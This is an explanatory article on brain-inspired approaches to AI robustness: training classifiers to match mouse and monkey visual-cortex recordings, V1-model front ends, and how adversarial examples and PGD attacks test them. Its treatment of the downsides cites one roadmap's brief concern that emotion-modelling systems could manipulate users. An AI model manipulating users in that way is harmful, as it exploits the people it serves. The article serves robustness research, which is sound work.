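# Using brain data and brain-like architectures to make AI systems safer

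## The idea of making AI safer by copying the brain

Brain-inspired AI safety is a line of research that tries to make artificial neural networks more dependable by copying something from biological brains. Some researchers train networks to imitate recordings of living neurons. Others build known features of the visual cortex into the network. Still others try to work out which outcomes the brain's learning system rewards, so that an AI system could pursue something similar. This research is part of a wider field called NeuroAI. Most of the safety research dates from 2019 or later, and most of its experiments use fairly small networks that classify photographs.

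### The argument

The case for copying the brain starts with what people do well. A driver recognises a pedestrian through rain and a dirty windscreen. A child tries an unfamiliar climbing frame one rung at a time. People work out what a vague request means, and they often cooperate with others whose aims differ from their own. Other things equal, an AI system with these traits would be safer. The second premise is that the traits come from the brain's structure and the way it learns. If that is right, engineers who identified the features responsible could build some of them into machines.

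Sinz, Pitkow and colleagues (2019), in *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence*, explain the middle step of the argument through inductive bias, which is everything other than training data that shapes how a learner generalises. Two learners trained on the same data can behave quite differently on new cases if their architectures or learning rules differ. Artificial networks have rather unspecific biases, so they often learn patterns that hold only in the training set. For example, a classifier whose training images show cows only in meadows may learn to detect grass instead of cows. Brains cope with much larger changes in their input, which suggests that evolution gave them better biases.

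Recordings of brain activity might then transfer some of that bias to a network. Labels specify which answer the network should give, but not how to reach it. Recordings add information about how an animal's visual system represents the same images, and a network that has to match both has fewer ways to go wrong. *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019) tested this hypothesis with recordings from mice.

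One objection is that humans are a poor model of safety, since they fight wars, favour their own group and reason with systematic biases. The usual reply is to copy only robust perception and the capacity for cooperation. This reply is more convincing for vision than for motives, whose useful and harmful parts may be impossible to separate. Brain-like machines could also create new hazards. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) lists the risk that systems that model emotion could manipulate users, and the difficulty of certifying systems that keep learning after release.

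A less obvious objection to the last step is that human vision may owe its robustness to moving eyes, years of development and the constant use of a body. If so, copying one brain area's responses might not reproduce that robustness. Only experiments can settle this, and nearly all of those done so far have used one narrow test.

### Adversarial examples

That test is the adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong, though a person barely notices the change. The best-known one is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which starts with a photograph that Google's image classifier GoogLeNet correctly labelled a panda. The researchers shifted every input value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, in whichever direction raised the network's error. The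 changed picture looks the same to a person, but the network labels it a gibbon (the example is reprinted in the 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*).

Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such a small change can have a large effect because it adds up across many inputs. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average size $m$. An attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so a shift of 0.007 in each changes the total by roughly 1,050 times the average weight. Deep networks are not linear overall, but many of their components behave in a nearly linear way, and the same attack works on these networks.

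Another explanation, compatible with this one, is that photographs contain many faint patterns that predict the right label in the training set but fail under a tiny disturbance. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, fragile or not. This explanation matters more for brain-inspired work because, if it is right, a better inductive bias could steer the network toward sturdier patterns.

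An attack needs a size limit, or the attacker could simply swap the panda for a gibbon. Researchers use two limits above all. Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, the list of changes to the individual input values:

- The L-infinity limit, $\max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$, caps the change to any one value. Every pixel may move a little.
- The L2 limit, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \epsilon$, caps the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images. The attacker may spend the whole allowance on a few pixels or spread it thinly.

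The same number is a much looser limit on L-infinity distance than on L2 distance. On a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, a common L-infinity limit for small colour images is 8/255, or about 0.03. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 image by that much moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.74.

The panda attack takes a single step. It computes the gradient, which indicates for each input value whether raising it would raise or lower the model's error, and moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ accordingly. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method's designers wanted speed and made no attempt to find the smallest harmful change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is stronger. It takes many small steps of size $\alpha$, recomputing the gradient at each one, and whenever a step leaves the permitted region it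 moves the image back to the nearest permitted point:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on image $x$ with correct label $y$, $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, and $\Pi$ moves the image back into the region. PGD is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker can see the model's weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and may build adversarial examples on a similar model, hoping they also fool the target.

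Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main reason for treating PGD as a serious test. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar error levels, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But a defence can make gradients uninformative without making the model more robust, so researchers also run AutoAttack, a standard set of different attacks, before they believe a claimed defence.

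The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Reports of the score have to name the attack because accuracy varies with it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' best network kept 46% accuracy against white-box PGD with an L-infinity limit and more than 64% against transferred attacks.

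That network owed its robustness to adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made against it. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part searches for the most damaging perturbation in the permitted set $S$, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting average error over the training data. In practice, PGD runs the inner search for each batch of images, so ten attack steps add ten gradient computations per batch. Adversarial training therefore takes a lot of computation, and Mądry and colleagues found that it needs larger networks than ordinary classification does.

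Training on random noise is no substitute for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a type of network called maxout on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Under their one-step attack, with an L-infinity limit of 0.25, the ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%, though against the same kind of attack used in training. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86% to 90%. Random changes mostly cancel out when the network sums its inputs, whereas an attacker's changes all push the sum the same way. A brain-inspired network that handles grainy pictures well may therefore be no better at resisting attacks. Even if it resists attacks better than an ordinary network, it still needs to be compared with an adversarially trained one, which is a harder test.

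### Brain areas and recordings

Most of the experiments draw on the visual system of mice or macaque monkeys. Signals from the eye enter the cortex at the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the brain. Many V1 neurons respond to an edge or bar at a particular angle in one small part of the visual field. In monkeys, signals then pass through further areas, including V4, to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage that supports object recognition. The layers of an image classifier roughly parallel this sequence. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) cites earlier work in which the middle layers of such networks best predicted V4 responses and the later layers best predicted IT responses. Researchers therefore speak of a network's "V1 layer" or "IT layer" and try to match each to its brain area.

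They record neurons in three main ways.

Electrodes are thin conductors that pick up the electrical pulses of nearby cells with millisecond timing. Implanting them requires surgery, and they usually reach few cells. The macaque recordings that Jain and colleagues used covered 166 neurons in V1, 88 recording sites in V4 and 168 sites in IT.

Calcium imaging uses a microscope and a protein that glows when calcium flows into an active neuron. It tracks electrical pulses indirectly and more slowly, but it captures far more cells. Li and colleagues recorded about 8,000 at once. They chose mice because the genetic tools for such large recordings exist for that species, but conceded that mouse vision is less sophisticated than a primate's.

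Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. It needs no surgery, so it suits human volunteers who listen to stories or read. Its resolution is limited because each point in a scan averages over tens of thousands of neurons, and blood flow lags behind activity by seconds. The April 2026 article *Human brain data* also discusses electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measure the brain's electrical and magnetic fields from outside the skull.

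Li and colleagues reason that an adversarial image and its original look the same to a person by definition, so the brain probably responds similarly to both, and a network with brain-like responses should inherit that stability. This inference is plausible for a late visual area such as IT but weaker for V1, which Jain and colleagues describe as highly sensitive to slight changes in the image. Early visual neurons can respond differently to two pictures that look alike to a person.

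### From a hypothesis to a roadmap

The experimental programme took shape in 2019, when *Engineering a less artificial intelligence* appeared in the journal *Neuron*. Jain and colleagues trace the "neural co-training" hypothesis to this paper. The hypothesis is that a network that learns a task and learns to predict neural responses at the same time should develop more robust representations. All five of the paper's authors also worked on the mouse experiment, which followed within months and reported better accuracy on noisy and adversarial images.

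In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues found that image classifiers whose internal responses better matched those of the monkey primary visual cortex (V1) also withstood adversarial attacks better. They then designed networks with a simulated V1 as the first stage.

According to Jain and colleagues, Federer, Xu, Fyshe and Zylberberg trained a small network in 2020 to match recordings from monkey V1, which made it more accurate and more resistant to wrong training labels. But the gains were similar when random data with matching statistics replaced the real recordings. Some of the benefit may therefore come from adding almost any structured penalty to training, so a convincing experiment has to include random data of this kind as a control.

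The fullest statement of the safety case is *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a technical roadmap by Patrick Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli, Joanne Peng and eleven co-authors, published in November 2024 and revised in April 2025. The Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropic organisation that supports longevity and neuroscience research, funded it. The roadmap evaluates proposals to reverse-engineer sensory systems, build better cognitive architectures, fine-tune AI systems on brain data, and infer the brain's loss functions, which are the quantities it learns to reduce. It also evaluates proposals to simulate animals with bodies, build detailed biophysical models of brains, develop an evolutionary curriculum for AI systems, and use neuroscience methods to interpret neural networks. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes many of these ideas as embryonic. The six cases below concern brain data, cortex-like architecture,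 and models of sensory and value systems.

The roadmap sorts its proposals into three categories of AI safety that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, drew up in 2018. Robustness means a system stays within safe limits when conditions change or someone attacks it. Specification means the system pursues what its designers intended. Assurance means people can monitor and understand the system, and intervene while it runs.

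Matching a classifier to mouse visual cortex, giving a network a V1 front end and matching a network to monkey IT all aim at robustness. Sensory digital twins, which are networks that predict how recorded neurons respond to any stimulus, also aim mainly at robustness, although they might help with assurance if researchers can take them apart to see how robust perception works. Fine-tuning speech and language models on brain recordings aims partly at robustness, through better generalisation, and partly at specification, through representations of meaning closer to a person's. Only inferring the brain's reward function, the rule that assigns reward to outcomes, aims mainly at specification. It is also the furthest from a working experiment, and success at the other five would not make up for its absence, because a system can perceive the world reliably and still pursue the wrong goal.

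## Training an image classifier to match mouse visual cortex

Neural regularization adds a penalty to a network's training that pulls its internal representations toward recorded brain activity. The network still learns an ordinary task, such as naming the object in a photograph. Later work on this method builds on a 2019 experiment by Li and colleagues, who recorded from mouse V1.

### From recordings to a similarity matrix

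Li and colleagues showed mice 5,100 grayscale photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures, after reducing them to 64 by 36 pixels. Each mouse was awake, with its head fixed in place, and could run on a treadmill while the photographs appeared for half a second each. Each scan recorded about 8,000 neurons over 6,000 presentations, with 5,000 photographs shown once and the other 100 shown ten times.

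The repeated photographs allowed them to measure reliability. A neuron in the visual cortex may respond strongly to a picture on one showing and weakly on the next, partly because the animal has moved its eyes or started to run. Li and colleagues gave each neuron $a$ a weight equal to its signal-to-noise ratio:

$$w_a = \frac{\sigma_a}{\eta_a}$$

Here $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the neuron's average response across pictures, and $\eta_a^2$ is the variance of its response across repeats of the same picture. A neuron with $\sigma_a = 2$ and $\eta_a = 1$ gets a weight of 2, and one with the two values swapped gets a weight of 0.5.

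Li and colleagues used the weighted responses to measure how similarly mouse V1 responds to different pictures. For each picture, they listed the responses of all the neurons, subtracted the average list over all pictures, and scaled the result to length one. The similarity $S_{ij}$ of pictures $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of the two resulting lists. It is 1 if the two response patterns are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The table of these values for every pair of pictures is called a similarity matrix. It is a convenient training target because it describes relations between pictures, so it can be compared with the matrix of a network with any number of units, computed for the same pictures. The mouse matrices were also fairly stable. They varied less between scans, even across different animals and days, than similarities varied between single showings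 of the pictures.

Most of the photographs had appeared only once, so the similarities between the neural responses to them were noisy. For the 100 repeated photographs, similarities from single showings correlated at only 0.39 with similarities averaged over all showings. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, to predict each neuron's response. Its inputs were the picture and the mouse's pupil position, pupil size and running speed, so it could separate the effect of the picture from that of the mouse's behaviour. Similarities calculated from the predicted responses correlated at 0.73 with the averaged ones. Li and colleagues gave less weight to neurons whose responses the network predicted badly. Finally, they averaged the similarity matrices from eight scans into one target for the 5,000 photographs,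 which form about 12.5 million pairs.

### The similarity loss

The classifier was a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, and its task was a grayscale version of CIFAR-10. Each training step used two batches. A batch of CIFAR-10 pictures gave the ordinary classification error, and a batch of paired photographs from the mouse experiment gave the penalty. The mice therefore never had to look at the pictures in the classification task. The total loss was

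$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{similarity}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. For photographs $i$ and $j$, the penalty was

$$L_{\text{similarity}} = \left[\operatorname{arctanh}(S_{ij}^{\text{CNN}}) - \operatorname{arctanh}(S_{ij}^{\text{neural}})\right]^2$$

Suppose the network's similarity for a pair is 0.8 and the mouse's is 0.5. Arctanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, turns these into 1.10 and 0.55. The penalty is the square of their difference, about 0.30. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 20 in their main experiments, so an average penalty of 0.30 would add 6 to the total loss. That is more than twice the task loss of a ten-class classifier that guesses at random, which is about 2.3.

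The arctanh stretches both ends of the similarity scale. A gap of 0.3 adds only 0.09 to the loss when the two similarities are 0.15 and −0.15, but it adds 1.12 when they are 0.95 and 0.65. Mistakes about pairs with nearly identical responses therefore add the most to the loss.

Li and colleagues saw no principled way to decide in advance which network layer should correspond to V1, so they calculated similarities at five layers and combined them with trainable weights that summed to one. One layer ended up with nearly all the weight, usually the fifth and sometimes the first or ninth. The penalty therefore acted directly on an early or middle layer, and the later layers learned to classify from its output.

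### Results and controls

The first test used Gaussian noise. At the highest noise level, the network with the mouse penalty still classified about 50% of the pictures correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network without it. The penalty slightly reduced accuracy on clean pictures. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger network, ResNet-34, on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

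To find the source of the gain, the researchers trained three more versions of the network. In one, they shuffled the similarity matrix so that its values no longer matched the right pairs of photographs. This network was more robust to noise than the ordinary one but less robust than the one trained with the correct matrix. The form of the penalty therefore cannot account for the whole gain.

For another version, they took the similarities from a layer of VGG-19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Earlier research had found that layer to be the most like V1. The gain was again smaller, which rules out the idea that similarities from any good vision network would work as well.

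The last version used the raw recordings without the denoising step and did not show the same boost, evidently because the recordings were too noisy to use directly. But the successful target was the output of an artificial network fitted to mouse data, so some of the benefit could come from that network's own tendency to smooth the data rather than from the mouse data itself. A similar network fitted to something other than V1 would have been a useful further control.

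In the adversarial tests, Li and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that led to any wrong label for each of 1,000 test pictures, and they reported the median size instead of robust accuracy. They used PGD under the L-infinity limit and a boundary attack under the L2 limit. The boundary attack starts from a picture that the network already classifies differently and moves along the border between the two labels toward the original. They tried many step sizes for each attack and kept the most damaging setting.

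| Target of the similarity penalty | Median perturbation, L-infinity (PGD) | Median perturbation, L2 (boundary attack) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Shuffled mouse matrix | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| VGG-19 features | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse matrix from denoised responses | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The mouse matrix gave the best result under both limits, but this is less impressive than the noise result because the shuffled matrix alone produced about half of the improvement. An attacker could also fool even the best network in half of the cases by changing each pixel by less than one brightness step, which is 1/255, or about 0.0039, in an ordinary image file. Li and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training does far better, with a median of 0.029 under the L-infinity limit. They did not attack the version with raw recordings.

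They later tried seven kinds of attack on updated versions of the networks. In their supplementary text, they report clear gains in robustness under L-infinity, L2 and L1 (the sum of all the changes), but not under L0, which counts how many values the attacker changed. They argue that the gains are unlikely to come from uninformative gradients, since the L0 attacks worked equally well on every network.

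### Monkey recordings and the shuffled control

Mice have much blurrier vision than primates, so an obvious next step was to use monkeys. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) recorded 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques that looked at about 24,000 photographs. They trained their classifier, a VGG-19, to predict each neuron's response directly instead of matching a similarity matrix. Li and colleagues had decided against this because it predicts each response as a weighted sum of the network's units, and the weights can compensate for many differences between the network's representation and the brain's.

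As in the mouse experiment, Safarani and colleagues first fitted a predictive network to the recordings. They used it to generate responses to the 100,000 training pictures of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and trained the classifier on both tasks with the same pictures. The combined loss was

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_c^2}L_{\text{class}} + \frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}L_{\text{neural}} + \log\sigma_c + \log\sigma_n$$

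where training adjusts $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_n$ along with the network's weights. A larger $\sigma_n$ reduces the influence of the neural task, but it also raises the $\log\sigma_n$ term, so training cannot simply switch the neural task off. This replaces the hand-picked $\alpha$ of the mouse experiment.

Safarani and colleagues tested the network on 14 kinds of distortion, including noise, blur and fog. They divided its accuracy on each by an ordinary network's accuracy and averaged the ratios. The network with monkey data scored 118%, which would typically mean getting 23.6% of distorted pictures right where the ordinary network got 20%. The score was 98% with shuffled responses and 109% with the real recordings instead of the predicted ones. Accuracy improved on nine of the 14 distortions, but not on the weather effects as a group. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 49.3% to 46.3%.

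In Safarani and colleagues' experiment, shuffled responses gave no benefit, so this control is stronger evidence than the mouse one that the brain data itself improved robustness. Networks that predicted V1 better also tended to be more robust, even after accounting for differences in clean accuracy. But Safarani and colleagues tested only distortions, not adversarial attacks.

In *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019; journal version 2020) used public recordings of 392 V1 neurons from three anaesthetised macaques. They trained CORnet-Z, a very small network, on CIFAR-100 and added a penalty that pushed an early layer to match the monkeys' similarity matrix. The penalty applied only during the first 10 of 100 passes through the training data. Shuffled data did almost as well as real data on ordinary accuracy.

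The network's accuracy improved slightly, and the share of its mistakes that fell in the right broad category, such as labelling a mouse as a hamster, rose from 22.8% to 23.9%. Federer and colleagues then shuffled each neuron's responses across the pictures, which preserved its range of firing rates but removed all information about what it had responded to. With the shuffled data, accuracy was nearly as high as with the real data, and the share of mistakes in the right category was again 23.9%. Random numbers with the same mean and variance as the recordings also helped, though less.

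The similarity measure may explain this result. Federer and colleagues did not subtract the average response before comparing pictures, so even lists of unrelated random numbers score as fairly similar. For entries with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected similarity is roughly $\mu^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$. With V1's values of 0.495 and 0.582, that is about 0.42. Federer and colleagues also tried random numbers with a mean of 5, which did worse. The expected similarity for these numbers is about 0.99, so matching them pushes the network to represent all pictures in nearly the same way. The V1 matrix may therefore have helped mostly through its general level of similarity, which anyone could specify without recording from a monkey.

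*Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues, 2022) used the same recordings and small network but matched them more flexibly. Each recording session covered only about a hundred neurons, some of them unreliable, and a similarity matrix forces a whole layer of the network to resemble that sample. Pirlot and colleagues instead passed the layer's activity and the neural data through two more small networks, one for each, and trained these to make ten pairs of outputs correlate as strongly as possible. The comparison could then leave out parts of the layer that had no counterpart in the recordings.

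This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 47.4% to 52.3%, compared with 49.5% for Federer and colleagues' method. Training with shuffled data gave an accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of training with real data, but the network trained with real data better resisted small and moderate adversarial perturbations. This is the main evidence that robustness depends on V1's responses to particular pictures even where accuracy does not. It is weak evidence because Pirlot and colleagues used only the one-step attack from the panda example, which can miss perturbations that PGD would find.

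The accuracy gain also nearly disappeared in a stronger network, ResNet-50, where the best setting raised accuracy from 68.1% to 68.6% and heavier penalties lowered it. Pirlot and colleagues suspected that a network this good already forms fairly brain-like representations.

### Low spatial frequencies

These experiments did not show what the brain data had changed in the networks. One simple possibility is that it changed which spatial frequencies they relied on. Spatial frequency describes how finely brightness varies across a picture. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, while high frequencies carry fine texture and grain. Random noise and the perturbations that fool ordinary classifiers are both rich in high frequencies, so a network that relied mostly on low frequencies would be less sensitive to them.

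Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, tested this idea on networks trained with the mouse and monkey methods. They first ran new attacks on the networks, which also filled the gap left by Safarani and colleagues. Each attack had to produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder than producing any wrong label, so the results are not comparable with those of 2019. The mouse data raised the average L-infinity perturbation needed from 1.34/255 to 3.09/255, and the monkey data raised it from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255. The difference between these gains can't be attributed to species alone, because the two experiments also used different networks, datasets and penalties.

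They then measured the frequencies in the successful perturbations. For the ordinary network in the mouse comparison, half of the perturbation's power lay at frequencies below 0.442 times the pixel sampling rate. Training with mouse data lowered this midpoint to 0.316, so the attacker had to make coarser changes. In the monkey comparison, it fell only from 0.316 to 0.306.

A second test used hybrid pictures, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another from a different class. Raising the cut-off between them includes more of the first photograph, and at some cut-off, the switching point, the network becomes more likely to give that photograph's label. A lower switching point means a stronger preference for low frequencies. On a scale where 1 is the highest frequency a picture can hold, the mouse data lowered the switching point from 0.528 to 0.371,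 and the monkey data lowered it from 0.426 to 0.376.

The difference fits the known physiology of the two animals. A typical mouse V1 neuron prefers patterns with about 0.04 cycles per degree of visual angle. The photographs in the mouse experiment were about 67.5 degrees high, so the preferred pattern would repeat only 2.7 times over the picture. Macaque V1 neurons prefer about 2.43 cycles per degree, or 16.3 repeats over the smaller pictures shown to the monkeys. The similarities in the mouse matrix were therefore between coarse versions of the photographs.

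If a preference for low frequencies fully explained the robustness, blurring the input should also make a network robust. In the same 2023 paper, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary ResNet-18 a fixed first layer that replaced each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. They chose a blur width of 1.5 pixels, which kept accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures at around 90%. They report that this made the network about as robust as several models designed for robustness, and that those models also favoured low frequencies. Wider blurs eventually made the network worse on distorted pictures. On ImageNet, robustness followed the degree of blurring less closely, which suggests that some useful features of larger photographs are not low-frequency.

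Blurring the images, which takes a single line of code, may therefore give much of the same benefit as training on the mouse data. Li and colleagues did not compare the mouse-trained network with the blurred one, because it worked on grayscale pictures and the others on colour. A direct test would apply the same blur to the input of grayscale networks trained with and without the mouse penalty, and check whether the penalty still helped.

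A preference for low frequencies may not be enough to make a model robust. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a model that relied on low-frequency information yet had no resistance to a 20-step PGD attack. It concludes that robust models extract more useful information from the same low frequencies. A blur layer changes what a network learns, and also weakens the fine-grained part of an attacker's perturbation before the classifier receives it.

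Safarani and colleagues had already found a sign that their monkey-trained network did more than filter out fine detail. They reconstructed noisy pictures from the activity of its V1-like layer, capping total contrast so that only the features to which the layer was most sensitive would survive. They then adjusted the original noisy pictures to have exactly the same mix of frequencies as the reconstructions. The reconstructions still had less background noise and stronger edges, and they emphasised the parts of a scene that tend to attract a viewer's gaze. If the network had only been filtering out fine detail, the two sets of pictures should have matched.

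The most direct test, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, May 2026), studied ResNet-18 networks that an earlier project had matched to fMRI scans of people viewing photographs. The networks sorted pictures into 50 ImageNet classes, and the study attacked them using PGD with L-infinity limits from 1/255 to 7/255. Networks matched to later visual areas were more robust than those matched to V1 and outperformed controls with shuffled or random data. They also relied more on low spatial frequencies, and this reliance had a rank correlation of 0.87 with robustness across the networks. The correlation was 0.98 for reliance on a band of medium frequencies that people depend on to recognise objects.

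Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to prefer these frequencies without using any brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they scrambled the structure of every frequency outside a chosen band, so that only that band carried reliable information. Training networks to prefer the medium band, or both the low and medium bands, made them less robust. Training them to prefer low frequencies gave at best a modest gain in robustness, smaller than the gain from brain data, even though it shifted the networks toward low frequencies far more than the brain data had. The new networks' representations were also hardly closer to those in the human brain. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequency is mostly a by-product of learning brain-like representations.

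This is consistent with the success of the blur layer. Shao and colleagues changed the training pictures but not the test pictures, so their networks could still respond to fine perturbations. They accept that a preference built into the architecture might work better. They also warn that a blur layer alters the gradients that white-box attacks use, which makes the layer's apparent robustness harder to interpret.

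What brain data adds probably depends on which brain it comes from. Mouse V1 may have contributed little beyond a preference for coarse detail. The monkey and human data seem to have contributed something more, which nobody has yet identified with confidence. Shao and colleagues suggest that it lies in the geometry of the representation, where pictures of the same class form tighter clusters that are easier to separate. According to them, earlier work reproduced some of the robustness by giving networks only the coarse geometric properties of human brain responses. If that holds up, engineers might eventually write the useful property directly into the loss and do without recordings. The idea would still need testing on other kinds of network, because all of these experiments used convolutional ones. Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate,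 may not have the same weaknesses.

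## Replacing a network's first layers with a model of primary visual cortex

A V1 front end makes a network resemble V1 more directly than neural regularization does. Researchers replace the network's first layers with a fixed model of V1. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* introduced the best-known version, the VOneBlock. Its designers call any network that contains one a VOneNet.

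### Networks that predict V1 are harder to attack

Dapello and colleagues started with 30 image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. Three were ResNet-50 networks with adversarial training. The other 27 were trained without it and ranged from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to newer families such as DenseNet and ResNeXt.

Dapello and colleagues scored each network's resemblance to V1 using recordings of 102 macaque V1 neurons responding to 450 pictures of natural textures and noise patterns. They predicted each neuron's response from the activity in one layer of the network, then checked the predictions on pictures left out of the fit. They scored robustness by averaging the network's accuracy under three PGD attacks with different size limits, all of them tiny. The L-infinity limit was 1/1020, a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image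 file. They chose such weak attacks because stronger ones reduced every ordinary network's accuracy to nearly zero, which would have left few differences to explain.

The two scores had a correlation of 0.85 across all 30 networks, and 0.73 without the three adversarially trained ones. With attacks four times as strong, the correlation across all 30 was 0.82, but the three adversarially trained networks probably account for much of that correlation.

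The adversarially trained networks predicted V1 better than any of the others, even though nobody had trained them on brain data. Robustness might therefore produce the resemblance to V1, rather than the other way around, or a third property, such as a preference for coarse patterns, might produce both. Building V1 into a network and then attacking it is a better test of whether resembling V1 makes a network robust.

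### Inside the V1 front end

The front end processes a picture in three steps: filtering, a nonlinearity and noise.

Each filter is a Gabor function, a striped pattern that fades out toward its edges. Neuroscientists have long used these functions to describe V1 neurons. The formula is

$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y}\exp\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x'^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{y'^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right)\right]\cos(2\pi f x' + \varphi)$$

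where $x'$ and $y'$ are positions measured across and along the stripes. The cosine draws stripes with spatial frequency $f$, and $\varphi$ shifts them sideways. The exponential makes them fade out, at a rate set by $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$.

Dapello and colleagues randomly sampled the angles, frequencies, sizes and shapes of 512 filters from distributions that earlier studies had measured in V1 neurons. To convert those measurements into pixels, they assumed that a picture 224 pixels wide spans 8 degrees of the visual field. The filters then stay fixed. They are 25 pixels wide, compared with 7 for the learned filters in ResNet-50's first layer, so they can detect much coarser patterns.

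Half of the filters feed simple cells and half feed complex cells, the two main types of V1 neuron in the model. A simple cell passes on its filter's output if it is positive and otherwise gives zero. A complex cell combines two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

$$C = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{c_1^2 + c_2^2}$$

This makes the complex cell's response depend much less on exactly where a stripe falls. If the two filters output 3 and 4, the complex cell's response is about 3.5. If the picture then moves slightly and the outputs become 5 and 0, the response is still about 3.5, whereas a simple cell that used only the first filter would go from 3 to 5.

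The last step adds noise to imitate the variability of real neurons. When a monkey sees the same picture repeatedly, the variance of a V1 neuron's pulse count is roughly equal to its mean. The front end first rescales its responses so that their average is 0.324, the average pulse count of real neurons over 25 milliseconds. It then adds Gaussian noise whose variance equals each unit's response. An average response of 0.324 therefore gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.57, which is larger than the response itself. The noise stays on during both training and use.

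A small trainable layer compresses the 512 channels to the number that the rest of the network takes as input, and ordinary ImageNet training adjusts this layer and all the layers after it. No part of the network trains on neural recordings. The 102-neuron data set served only to score models, and the front end explained 37.5% of the variance in those neurons' responses. That was more than any network without adversarial training explained, and about the middle of the range for the three networks trained with it.

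### Accuracy on clean, attacked and corrupted pictures

Dapello and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with the V1 front end to a standard ResNet-50 and to two versions that other groups had trained for robustness. One of these was adversarially trained with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. The other was trained on images with noise designed to confuse the network and on images redrawn in different artistic styles.

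The white-box column below shows mean accuracy over six PGD settings: the three weak attacks described earlier and the same three at four times the strength. The corruption column shows mean accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of pictures altered by 15 kinds of corruption (noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion), each at five levels of severity.

| ResNet-50 version | Clean | White-box attacks | Corruptions |
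|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Noise and style training | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |
| V1 front end | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

Against these attacks, the V1 front end gave accuracy within about a percentage point of adversarial training's. It lost far less accuracy on clean images and avoided the extra computation that adversarial training needs. The front end also made AlexNet and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual cortex, more robust.

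However, the choice of attacks favours the V1 front end. The largest L-infinity limit in the average is 1/255, a quarter of the limit used to train the adversarially trained network. That network lost 13 points of clean accuracy in exchange for protection against larger perturbations, which the average doesn't measure. At 4/255, the accuracy of the network with the V1 front end was close to chance. The front end let ResNet-50 withstand perturbations about four times as large as before, which is a real improvement, but from a very low starting point.

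Accuracy on corrupted images rose by only 1.2 percentage points overall, with large gains on some types of corruption and large losses on others. It rose from 47.0% to 63.3% on pixelated images but fell from 43.6% to 30.1% on images with fog.

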